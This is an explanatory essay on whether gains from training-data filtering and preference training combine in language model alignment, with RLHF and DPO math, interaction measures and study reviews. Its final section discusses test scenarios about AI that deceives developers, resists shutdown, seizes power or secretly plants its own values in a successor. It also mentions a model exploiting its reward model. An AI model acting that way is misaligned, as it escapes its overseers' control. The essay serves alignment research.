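# Whether gains from data filtering and preference training add together in language model alignment

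## Where filtering and preference training act on a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Aligning a model means getting it to behave as its developers and users intend: to help with ordinary requests, refuse dangerous ones, and avoid deceit and abuse. Developers can work towards this by data filtering, which removes items from the training data using a rule, a classifier or a score. They can also use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers where someone has marked one as better. Many developers do both, but the combined gain may not equal the sum of the gains from each alone. A filter may prevent a habit that preference training would have removed anyway, or it may take away material that the later training needed.

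Data filtering and preference training act at different points in a model's training. Suppose, for example, that a user asks the trained model for a text message that looks like it came from a bank and gets the reader to type in a password.

### One request, five stages

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each next token in a huge text corpus. Reflection, for example, trained Beam, a model with publicly released weights, on 23.8 trillion tokens (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The corpus probably contains phishing messages that victims pasted into forums, police warnings that quote them, and novels about fraudsters. Although nobody gives the model requests at this stage, the model learns from these documents what a phishing message looks like and what kind of text tends to follow a request for one. A developer can filter at this stage by removing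 documents from the corpus.

Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller amount of selected text. Reflection used it mainly to extend Beam's context window to a million tokens. The same filters apply, but each document makes up a larger share of the training text at this stage.

Everything after that is post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. The bank request now comes with a reply, perhaps a refusal and an offer to explain how to spot such messages. The developer can filter the examples, most simply by removing any whose reply contains the requested message.

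Each example in preference training has one request and two replies, one chosen and one rejected. A developer can drop pairs whose label looks wrong or whose replies barely differ. Preference data usually contains some pairs like these. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists ways that human judgements go wrong: annotators hurry, they sometimes prefer evasive answers, and a malicious one can plant bad examples. It also cites a study by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

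In reinforcement learning, the training data consists of prompts without replies. The model writes several replies to each prompt, a reward model or some other judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer can filter only the prompts in advance, and the aim can be nearly the opposite of a pretraining filter's. For example, Reflection dropped the safety prompts that Beam already handled reliably after SFT, leaving in the harmful requests that Beam still got wrong.

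### Removing, rewriting, labelling, adding

People often use "filtering" loosely for anything done to data. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) gives a more precise account. A utility function assigns each item a number, such as a classifier's estimate that the text is abusive. A selection mechanism then uses that number to decide how many times the item appears in the final training set, so it can remove the item, keep one copy or repeat it. Albalak and colleagues note that "filtering" generally refers to methods that only include or remove items. They class edits inside an item, such as cutting lines out of a web page, as a different operation.

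Removing the forum post with the phishing message leaves the model knowing a little less about phishing. Rewriting the post might turn it into a warning without the original wording. Labeling it keeps the text but puts a marker in front that classes it as fraud, so the model learns the content together with the marker. A developer could also leave the post as it is and use upsampling, which means adding more text of a chosen kind, in this case new documents in which an assistant declines to write such messages. There is no reason to expect these four methods to interact with later preference training in the same way.

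Experiments often change several of them at once, partly because the changes are hard to separate. Removing documents raises the share of all the others, and a developer who wants to keep the number of training tokens fixed has to fill the gap with repeated or new text. The filtered model then differs from its baseline both in what was removed and in what replaced it. Reflection separated these two effects for ordinary text quality. It sorted English web text into twenty quality tiers, kept the top nine, and repeated the best of the kept text up to about twice. Compared with even sampling from the same nine tiers, this schedule raised compute efficiency by roughly 10%. Compute efficiency is the compute that a baseline recipe would need to reach the same prediction loss, divided by the compute actually used. An alignment experiment needs a similar control before anyone can attribute its result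 to the filter.

### What preference training optimises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps: collecting human judgements, fitting a reward model to them, and training the language model to score well on that reward model. Casper and colleagues trace its present form to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the mathematics. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, a network with parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$ a score. The Bradley-Terry formula converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

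$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad r_w = r_\phi(x,y_w), \quad r_l = r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. If the refusal of the bank request scores two points above the reply that complies, the formula gives an 88% chance that a person prefers the refusal. To fit the reward model, the developer picks the $\phi$ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

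$$\mathcal{L}_r(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the language model, with parameters $\theta$, answers $x$ with $y$. RLHF maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

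The first term is the reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. The positive number $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards strange text that the reward model scores higher than it should.

The penalty is also the point at which earlier filtering enters the formula. The best possible solution has a closed form:

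$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. Compare a complying answer $y_c$ with a refusal $y_r$, take logarithms, and $Z(x)$ drops out:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)}{\beta}$$

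The first term on the right comes from the earlier training stages and includes any effect of filtering that survived SFT. The second comes from the reward. In this idealised case, the two contributions therefore add in log-odds, though not necessarily in percentage points. The result assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the filter leaves the reward model unchanged. The second assumption fails if the developer builds the reward model from the same filtered base.

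Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. It solves the closed form for $r$, puts the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, where $Z(x)$ cancels again, and trains the language model directly on the pairs. A score computed from the language model itself takes the place of the reward model's:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

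The DPO loss for a single pair is then

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

and training minimises its average over $\mathcal{D}$. The loss falls as the model raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with both measured against the starting model. At the first step $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every pair has the same loss, $\log 2$, whether or not the model already preferred the refusal. A pair with the wrong label simply pushes the wrong way.

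Real runs stop short of the optimum, and what happens on the way there may look different. Reflection models the spread of a behaviour during reinforcement learning with an equation borrowed from population genetics:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, p(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of sampled answers that show the behaviour, $L$ is its log-odds, $t$ is training time, $g$ is how many standard deviations the behaviour's reward sits above that of the alternatives, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. Training hardly changes the log-odds of a rare behaviour, because $p(1-p)$ is small. If the model complies with the bank request 30% of the time, $p(1-p)$ is 0.21. If it complies 3% of the time, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.03, and the log-odds shift at roughly a seventh of the speed. If a filter had already made compliance rare, reinforcement learning would add less, and the two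 gains would overlap.

That last step is an inference. Reflection fitted the constant on a single run and found that a companion equation for gains in reward predicted them fairly well across 318 runs (a correlation of 0.79, against 0.46 for a simpler predictor). This is decent evidence about reinforcement learning, but it doesn't test filters. The closed form suggests that the contributions add in log-odds, while the equation for a run in progress suggests that they overlap, so the mathematics alone won't settle whether the gains add.

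### Four measures of the outcome

Researchers who combine the two methods mostly report one of four numbers.

- The misalignment rate is the share of test scenarios in which a model picks the action marked as misaligned, for instance hiding a mistake when it could report it.
- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. If it writes the bank message, that counts as a success for the attacker.
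- A toxicity score is a classifier's rating of how abusive or offensive a text is. Researchers may average it over many outputs or count the outputs above some threshold, so scores from different studies rarely compare directly.
- The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a human or model judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Human raters gave Beam a win rate of 56.3% over GLM-5.2, another open-weight model.

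Lower is better for the first three. But a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so the figure means little without a count of the harmless requests it also refused. Reflection uses ASR for the share of episodes in which an agent carries out an instruction that an attacker planted in, say, an email, so Beam's 3.1% and 3.6% on two such tests are not rates of compliance with harmful requests. The nearest equivalent is about 11%, from a separate evaluation in which Beam refused 88.9% of harmful requests or steered them to something safer. It answered 81.5% of the harmless ones.

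### Beam: both methods, no separate effects

Beam is a useful current example because Reflection describes both halves of the model's safety work. Before pretraining, Reflection removed duplicates and sexually explicit material, scrubbed sensitive personal data, and excluded exploit collections and malware source code. It lists detectors for individual harms as future work, so the forum post with the phishing message may well have stayed in the training data.

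For SFT, a model with Reflection's safety policy in its instructions wrote several candidate answers to each request, with reasoning. A judge model discarded answers that complied with harmful requests or refused benign ones. Another model rewrote the remaining answers to remove recitations of the policy from the reasoning, and the policy was left out of the prompts used in training. Safety examples made up only 1.6% of the SFT data for the "alignment teacher", a version of the model specialised in safety and conversation.

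Reflection then applied reinforcement learning, with five harmful prompts for every harmless one and a judge that penalised both harmful compliance and needless refusal. Separately, it used human preferences to make answers more helpful. Annotators compared pairs of answers, and Reflection used their judgements to calibrate a generative reward model, a language model that compares Beam's answer with a fixed alternative and returns one of five verdicts. An early version of this method collapsed when the model learned to exploit the reward model. Finally, Reflection distilled the alignment teacher and a second specialist, trained for coding and reasoning, into one model that learned to match the token probabilities of both.

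Reflection reports the effect of each of these stages as a relative change from the previous one. Reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and cut compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Distillation then partly reversed both effects, lowering refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raising compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. All of these checkpoints were trained on the same filtered corpus, and the comparison starts from a model that had already been through safety SFT, so the figures don't isolate the effect of either filtering or safety post-training.

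The results by type of harm are suggestive but inconclusive. Beam's highest refusal rate, 96.0%, is for sexual content, which is also the clearest case where the pretraining filter and refusal training targeted the same content. The rate for fraud, the bank message's category, is 92.4%, although no filter specifically targeted fraud. The difference could come from the filter, the test prompts, or how easy sexual requests are to recognise.

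To find out, Reflection would have had to pretrain Beam again without the safety filter, and the original run used 6,144 GPUs for nearly four weeks. Testing this on smaller models would take less compute, and Reflection already had some, with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, that it used to compare classifiers for web-text quality. But it judged those comparisons mainly by prediction loss, which is a poor measure of whether a model will write the bank message.

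## What it means for two gains to add

A test of whether the gains from filtering and preference training add together needs four models: one with neither, one with filtering alone, one with preference training alone, and one with both. All four should otherwise go through the same training and take the same test. Beam's results could not show whether the gains add.

Suppose a developer builds all four and counts how often each gives a harmful answer to a fixed set of requests, with these invented results:

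| | No preference training | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 40% | 10% |
| Filtered text | 20% | 5% |

Write $h_{00}$ for the harmful rate with neither method, $h_{10}$ for filtering alone, $h_{01}$ for preference training alone and $h_{11}$ for both. The interaction is

$$I = h_{11} - h_{10} - h_{01} + h_{00}$$

VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, use the same quantity to study how causes of disease combine. In the example it comes to 5 − 20 − 10 + 40 = 15 percentage points. Rearranging the formula gives

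$$(h_{00} - h_{11}) = (h_{00} - h_{10}) + (h_{00} - h_{01}) - I$$

so the joint gain is the sum of the separate gains minus the interaction, or 35 = 20 + 30 − 15.

The gains are additive if $I$ is zero, overlapping if it is positive and reinforcing if it is negative. The signs swap for a measure where higher is better. The gains conflict if the model with both methods does worse than the better of the two single-method models. In the example, that would mean a rate above 10%. When each method helps on its own, conflict is an extreme case of overlap, because it happens exactly when $I$ exceeds the smaller of the two gains.

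### The answer depends on the scale

Percentage points are only one way to measure a gain. A researcher could also use ratios (the filter halves the harmful rate) or log-odds, the logarithm of the harmful rate divided by the harmless rate. The same four results then give three different answers:

| Scale | Filtering alone | Preference training alone | Both, if the gains added | Both, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
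| Percentage points | −20 | −30 | −50 (a rate of −10%) | −35 (5%) |
| Ratio | ×0.5 | ×0.25 | ×0.125 (5%) | ×0.125 (5%) |
| Log-odds | −0.98 | −1.79 | −2.77 (4%) | −2.54 (5%) |

The gains overlap heavily in points, are exactly independent as ratios, and overlap slightly in log-odds.

The scale also matters in real data. VanderWeele and Knol give an example from lung cancer, where the risk was 0.11% for people with neither risk factor, 0.67% with asbestos exposure alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. In percentage points, the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by about 3. As a ratio, it is only 0.78 times the product of the separate effects. They note that if two factors both have an effect, a lack of interaction in points implies an interaction in ratios, and vice versa. A claim that filtering and preference training "interact" is therefore not very informative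 unless it names the scale. Conflict is the exception because it depends only on which model has the lower rate, which is the same on all three scales.

Percentage points are usually the right scale for deciding how much harm to prevent. VanderWeele and Knol imagine having 100 doses of a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 9% in another. The cure rate rises by a larger factor in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but the doses cure five extra people in the second group and only three in the first. Likewise, a developer who already does preference training and is deciding whether to pay for a filter should care that the filter prevents 5 harmful answers per 100 such requests.

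Ratios can show whether the filter still removes the same fraction of harmful answers once preference training has removed most of them. In the example it does, halving the rate of harmful answers both with and without preference training. One would expect this if the two methods caught harmful answers independently, although other mechanisms could produce the same figures. But ratios give a different answer if the researcher counts harmless answers instead. Those rates are 60% with neither method, 80% with the filter, 90% with preference training and 95% with both, whereas multiplying the separate improvements would predict an impossible 120% for the combination.

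An interaction measured in log-odds has the same size whichever outcome the researcher counts. The idealised RLHF solution is also additive in log-odds, so this scale suits a test of that theory. However, the solution applies to each prompt separately. When rates are averaged over easy and hard prompts, the gains may not add in log-odds even if they do on every individual prompt.

Gains measured in percentage points are especially hard to interpret when a rate is near zero. In the example, the separate gains total 50 points but only 40 can be removed, so at least 10 of the 15 points of overlap are unavoidable. If preference training alone had reached 1%, the filter could have added at most one point, however well it worked. Overlap is therefore weak evidence that the filter is redundant when preference training alone already brings the rate close to zero, and a harder test would be more informative.

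Whether two gains add also depends on the scoring rule. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, score most of their attacks by sampling five answers and counting the attack as successful if any of them is harmful. If every prompt in the invented example had the same chance of a harmful answer, independently on each attempt, this rule would give the same four models rates of about 92%, 67%, 41% and 23%. The overlap would fall from 15 points to 7, and the gains measured as ratios would now reinforce each other.

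The simplest safeguard is to publish all four rates so that readers can calculate what they need. Knol and VanderWeele (2012) complained in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction* that epidemiologists often reported too little information to allow this, and supplied template tables.

### Why adding one step at a time isn't enough

Papers on training methods often report an ablation ladder, in which researchers start from a baseline and test the model after adding each component. A developer who adds the filter first would see the harmful rate fall from 40% to 20% to 5%, and would credit the filter with 20 points and preference training with 15. A developer who starts with preference training would see 40%, 10% and 5%, and would credit preference training with 30 points and the filter with only 5. Each ladder leaves out one of the four models, and whichever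 step comes first gets credit for the entire overlap. Pretraining filters come first in the pipeline, so a ladder in chronological order makes the filter look as useful as possible.

*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper about bank forecasts, handles the same problem with the Shapley value, which averages each component's contribution over all possible orders. Here, the Shapley value assigns 12.5 points to the filter and 22.5 to preference training. These figures add up to 35 and don't depend on the order, but two perfectly additive methods worth 12.5 and 22.5 points would get the same figures, so they don't show whether the gains add. Calculating them also requires all four models, and a researcher who has all four may as well report the interaction.

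Recent alignment work still uses ladders. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) adds four components in turn to a reinforcement learning method. One component, which supplies safe reference answers, raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24.3% to 49.7%. That gain was measured with the preceding component in place and the later ones absent, and it could be larger or smaller elsewhere in the sequence.

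*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares a baseline with a model given SFT and another given SFT followed by DPO. Comparing these three models can show what DPO adds after SFT, but not what DPO would do without SFT. The model with DPO beat the baseline slightly less often than the SFT-only model did, but in direct comparisons assessors favored it over the SFT-only model by a statistically inconclusive margin. Because a win rate depends on the opponent, a four-model comparison should at least use the same opponent for every model.

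### Interactions are harder to measure than gains

Retraining a model with a different random seed, which changes its initial weights or the order of its data, gives a slightly different harmful rate. Suppose this variation has standard deviation $s$ and is independent across the four models. Variances add, so the difference between two models has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, or about $1.4s$. The interaction combines four models, so its standard error is $2s$. If $s$ is 3 points, the 15-point interaction in the example is 2.5 standard errors from zero, while a 5-point interaction would be less than one standard error from zero.

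In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) compares the interaction with an average effect, such as the filter's gain averaged over models with and without preference training. The estimate of the average effect has half the standard error of the interaction estimate. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, detecting it as reliably takes a sample sixteen times as large. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and the interaction estimates that reached significance would be more than three times too large on average.

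The factor of sixteen depends on the interaction being small. In the invented example, the filter's average gain is 12.5 points and the interaction is 15, so the factor is just under three. A modest experiment can therefore detect a large overlap, but showing that two gains are nearly additive takes much more data.

Adding test prompts doesn't remove the variation between training runs. *SameFact* (2026) tests all four combinations of how a prompt frames a situation and which choices it offers. For two of its six models, the interactions were 12.1 points (95% interval 7.4 to 16.8) and 28.0 points (22.8 to 33.4). These intervals are useful because both factors are features of the prompt and the models stay fixed. Similar intervals for a training method would not include the variation between training runs.

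The size of that luck varies a lot. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, examined 50 pretraining runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and found mostly consistent training, with a few outlier runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the data order stayed the same. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeats one of its comparisons with three seeds. The average gain on downstream tasks stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 points, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. Fine-tuning can be noisy as well. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the standard deviation between seeds was 4.4 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe. With only three runs,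 the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. These are capability scores, and harmful rates could vary more or less.

Researchers usually run only one seed because more would cost too much. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) relies on single runs and estimates their variation by repeating only the last 10% of training on three different sets of data. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the three runs shared the first 90% of training, so this probably understates the variation between independent runs.

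A developer could save money by pretraining only twice, with and without the filter, and giving preference training to a copy of each model. The four results are then no longer independent, because both filtered models share the random variation from one pretraining run. If that variation shifts both rates equally, it cancels out of the interaction. But if preference training brings every model down to a similarly low rate, it also shrinks the shift in the preference-trained model, and much of the variation remains in the estimate. Repeating only the preference training wouldn't reveal this error.

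### Matching the amount of data

Filtering shrinks the corpus, so a model trained for one pass over the filtered text gets less training as well as cleaner text. It might give fewer harmful answers only because it is less capable of answering, which would look like a gain from the filter.

Some of the effect of this shortfall could cancel out of the interaction, since both filtered models share it. But a less capable base model may also learn less from preference pairs, and the shortfall would then affect the interaction too. One control is to delete the same number of randomly chosen tokens from the unfiltered corpus, which avoids having to add replacement text.

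Minder and colleagues give their filtered model the same batches as the baseline, including the harmful documents, but exclude every token in those documents from the loss so that the model never learns to predict them. This matches the data order and the number of training steps, but not quite the amount of learning, because the harmful documents made up 5.5% of the token budget.

The same problem arises after pretraining. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* varies the share of sampled answers that the method keeps for reinforcement learning. Keeping 75% worked best on all three models tested, while keeping 25% generally did worse than keeping everything. A strict filter may choose better examples and still produce worse results because too few remain. Training on a random 25% would show how much of the decline came from quantity alone.

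### What studies of combined interventions can identify

Research on combining interventions has often focused on the order in which they are applied. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of methods that edit a model's facts, make it forget dangerous knowledge, or compress it. They measured order-free error, which is how far the better of the two orders falls short of a perfect score, and order sensitivity, which is the difference between the two orders' scores. Compression often damaged earlier edits, and this damage could go undetected on a general knowledge test. For one pair of methods, order sensitivity was 0.24 for the success of edits but almost zero for general knowledge.

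Neither order-free error nor order sensitivity directly measures the interaction between two methods. A high order-free error could mean that the methods interfere or that one of them was already weak by itself. Kolbeinsson and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility as a possible confounder for one of their unlearning methods. Order sensitivity has little relevance to a pretraining filter, since the filter has to come before preference training.

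Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to alignment in *Defenses at Odds*. They applied pairs of safety, privacy and fairness defences in sequence, with DPO as one of the safety defences. In 57 of 144 sequences, the second defence improved its own target but weakened the protection from the first. For example, applying an unlearning method after DPO raised the attack success rate of a small Llama model from 46.7% to 51.0%, undoing 23% of DPO's gain. On a larger Gemma model, the same sequence lowered the rate from 26.7% to 14.4%.

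Meng and colleagues measure the share of the first gain that the second defence reverses by comparing the model with both defences to the model with only the first. This comparison leaves out the effect of the second defence alone. If unlearning would have raised the attack success rate just as much without DPO, the loss is an ordinary side effect of unlearning and the interaction is zero. Each defence also comes first in other sequences, so a researcher could calculate the interaction from the same results. But Meng and colleagues trained each sequence only once. They averaged attack success over three rounds of sampling, which doesn't capture variation in training, and they treat the count of 57 as a description of those runs.

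Each added intervention doubles the number of possible combinations. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) therefore tested a balanced 16 of the 32 combinations of five changes to a small model's architecture and optimiser, training each with two seeds. The main gains mostly combined. However, a gate on the attention layers lowered prediction loss by 0.019 when added alone to the baseline but had almost no average benefit across the selected combinations, so testing it only by itself would have been misleading. Because only half the combinations were tested, the estimated joint effect of any two changes also includes the joint effect of the other three, and repeating the runs cannot separate them. The study also measured prediction loss in models with about 51 million active parameters, so its findings may not carry over to harmful behaviour in an assistant.

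Crossing pretraining data with later training takes a lot of compute but is feasible. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens each, with different amounts and kinds of reasoning data, and then gave them different SFT data. Adding a small high-quality set to a large diverse one in pretraining made little difference before SFT but gave a 4% gain after it. If this is right, a researcher who checks only the base model could miss a gain that appears later. But Akter and colleagues used harder tests after SFT than before it, so the two figures aren't on the same scale, and part of the change may come from the tests.

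In alignment itself, Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections on values into pretraining documents and compared four models, which were trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, only in midtraining, at both times or never. The comparison can't isolate an interaction between early and late exposure, because the model with both was trained on every reflection twice, which mixes timing with quantity. A fifth model was trained on filtered data without reflections, but all five models received the same SFT in the main comparison, so it can't be used to measure how filtering interacts with later training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) likewise gave four differently pretrained models identical SFT and DPO, but they also tested the models before post-training, so the gains can be compared.

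## Filtering out text about misbehaving AI

The web contains a lot of text, from science fiction to AI safety research, about AI systems that deceive their makers, resist shutdown or seize power. A language model learns to predict this text, and its developers later tell it that it is an AI. If the AIs in its training data mostly misbehave, the model may continue the pattern. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment and test whether removing the text prevents it. They use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model (a model before any post-training) produces when a prompt gives it a role such as "AI assistant".

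### The corpora, the documents and the test

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of general web text and then on 50 billion midtraining tokens. For the filtered model, they wrote a keyword blocklist. Some terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models", were enough to remove a document. Others, such as "robot", did so only if a word like "kills" or "dangerous" also appeared. The researchers labelled 529 documents by hand and aimed to catch all 230 that showed AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the corpus. The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data.

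Documents resampled from the remaining data replaced the filtered text. This kept the number of training tokens equal, but the filtered model trained on more repeated text. After post-training, it averaged 0.48 on seven capability benchmarks, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered model, so a loss of general ability probably doesn't explain its answers.

The filter removed plenty of ordinary technical writing along with text about misbehaving AI, because its most frequent triggers included "machine learning", "transformers" and "neural networks". The experiment therefore measures the effect of removing most discussion of AI, good or bad. A narrower filter might do better or worse.

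Two more models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. Other language models wrote the documents in the style of research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. In them, an AI faces a high-stakes choice. It takes the aligned option in the positive documents, which explain why it avoided the alternative, and the misaligned option in the negative ones.

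The test has 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals that the developers specified or make it secretly loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, wrote 2,671 of the scenarios from articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents cover the scenarios from articles and podcasts but not those from the textbook, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per covered scenario. Each misalignment rate is an average over eight versions of the prompt (four layouts, each with the options in both orders). Random answers would give a rate of 50%.

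The shared post-training consisted of SFT on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs, of which about 26,000 concerned safety.

### Filtering and post-training mostly overlap

These are the misalignment rates on the article questions. Tice and colleagues tested the post-trained models with four system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message).

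| Stage and system prompt | Unfiltered | Filtered | Filter's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 44.7% | 30.9% | 13.8 |
| After, instructions for answering only | 34.9% | 30.8% | 4.1 |
| After, "AI assistant" | 41.0% | 31.4% | 9.6 |
| After, "helpful AI assistant" | 40.3% | 32.5% | 7.8 |
| After, "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" | 33.5% | 27.7% | 5.8 |

The paper reports the rates but not the interactions, which can be calculated from them. With the instructions-only prompt, filtering alone gains 13.8 points and post-training alone gains 9.8. If the gains were additive, the two together would gain 23.6 points. They actually gain 13.9, so the interaction is 9.7 points, and nearly all of post-training's gain overlaps with filtering's. Post-training took the filtered model from 30.9% to 30.8%.

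The shortfall is smaller with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. The separate gains are 13.8 and 11.2 points, and the joint gain is 17.0 points, which is 8.0 points less than their sum.

The overlap isn't just a floor effect, because the rates are far enough from zero, and it appears on the other scales too. Before post-training, the filtered model made 31% fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. Afterwards, it made only 12% fewer (instructions only) or 17% fewer (helpful, honest, and harmless). In log-odds, the filter's advantage fell from 0.59 to 0.19 or 0.27. Under the idealised formula for preference training, this advantage would not have changed. However, post-training also included SFT before DPO, and SFT may have caused most of the drop. The paper doesn't report rates for models with SFT alone, so the overlap can be attributed to post-training as a whole, but how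 much of it is due to preference training is unknown.

The difference in prompts is a more serious problem for the arithmetic. Before post-training, the prompt described the model as an AI and ended where the answer letter should come. After post-training, the model received the question as a chat message, and the instructions-only prompt did not mention AI. Some of the apparent gain from post-training could therefore come from the change of prompt.

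The "AI assistant" prompt is the closest match to the earlier wording. With that prompt, post-training alone gains only 3.7 points and the interaction falls to 4.2. The joint gain is 13.3 points, half a point less than the filter's gain alone. This technically counts as a conflict, but the difference is well within the noise. The filter's gain after post-training ranges from 4.1 to 9.6 points across the four prompts, even though the two models are the same each time. So the overlap seems fairly robust, but its size depends a lot on the prompt wording.

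The textbook questions show a somewhat stronger effect. Filtering cut the misalignment rate from 39.6% to 21.7% before post-training. Post-training then raised the filtered model's rate under all four prompts, to between 23.1% and 27.0%. The smallest increase, 1.4 points, is about the size of the measurement error, but the largest, 5.3 points, is harder to attribute to that error.

Post-training may have pulled every model towards a common middle rate. Across the 11 models in the study, which include several variants described below, rates on the article questions ranged from 0.9% to 73.5% before post-training and from 11.9% to 45.7% after it (instructions only). If so, post-training would also have shrunk the difference that filtering created.

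The safety data makes this more plausible because it came mostly from collections that teach a model to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, whereas the test covers deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues attribute the cases where post-training raised misalignment to this mismatch. Preference pairs about deception might have improved the filtered model as well, which could have brought the gains much closer to adding.

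### One run per model, and an unusual baseline

Each model comes from a single training run, and the published standard errors, mostly one to two points, cover only variation between prompt versions. If those errors are independent, the 9.7-point interaction has a standard error of about 3 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because that figure leaves out variation between training runs. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that training is fairly stable across seeds, but say they couldn't afford to check this on their own models.

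The unfiltered baseline needs particular caution. Its pretraining checkpoint came from an earlier project, while the team pretrained the filtered model itself. The baseline also had the strongest tendency in the study to choose an option because of its position in the list. Each prompt appears in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. Part of the gap between 44.7% and 30.9% could therefore reflect position bias instead of a preference for misaligned actions. If position bias raised the baseline's rate, the filter looks more effective than it is. The overlap would also look too large if post-training then made the model's answers depend more on the content of the options.

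### Filtering and positive documents

A developer could add text about well-behaved AI and leave the rest of the corpus alone. Before post-training, this worked far better than the filter. The misalignment rate on the article questions was 44.7% with neither method, 30.9% with the filter, 9.2% with the positive documents and 4.2% with both. The interaction depends on the scale:

| Scale | Filter alone | Documents alone | Both, if the gains added | Both, actual |
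|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | −13.8 | −35.5 | −49.3 (a rate of −4.6%) | −40.5 (4.2%) |
| Ratio | ×0.69 | ×0.21 | ×0.14 (6.4%) | ×0.09 (4.2%) |
| Log-odds | −0.59 | −2.08 | −2.67 (5.3%) | −2.91 (4.2%) |

The gains overlap by 8.8 percentage points, at least 4.6 of which are unavoidable. Measured as ratios or in log-odds, the gains slightly reinforce each other. But this reinforcement amounts to only a point or two in the final rate, which has a standard error of about one point. It also doesn't replicate on the textbook questions, where the four rates are 39.6%, 21.7%, 5.9% and 4.0%, and the gains overlap on all three scales. The safest reading is that the filter removed some of the misaligned choices that were left, but it's unclear from the data whether it removed more or less than its usual share.

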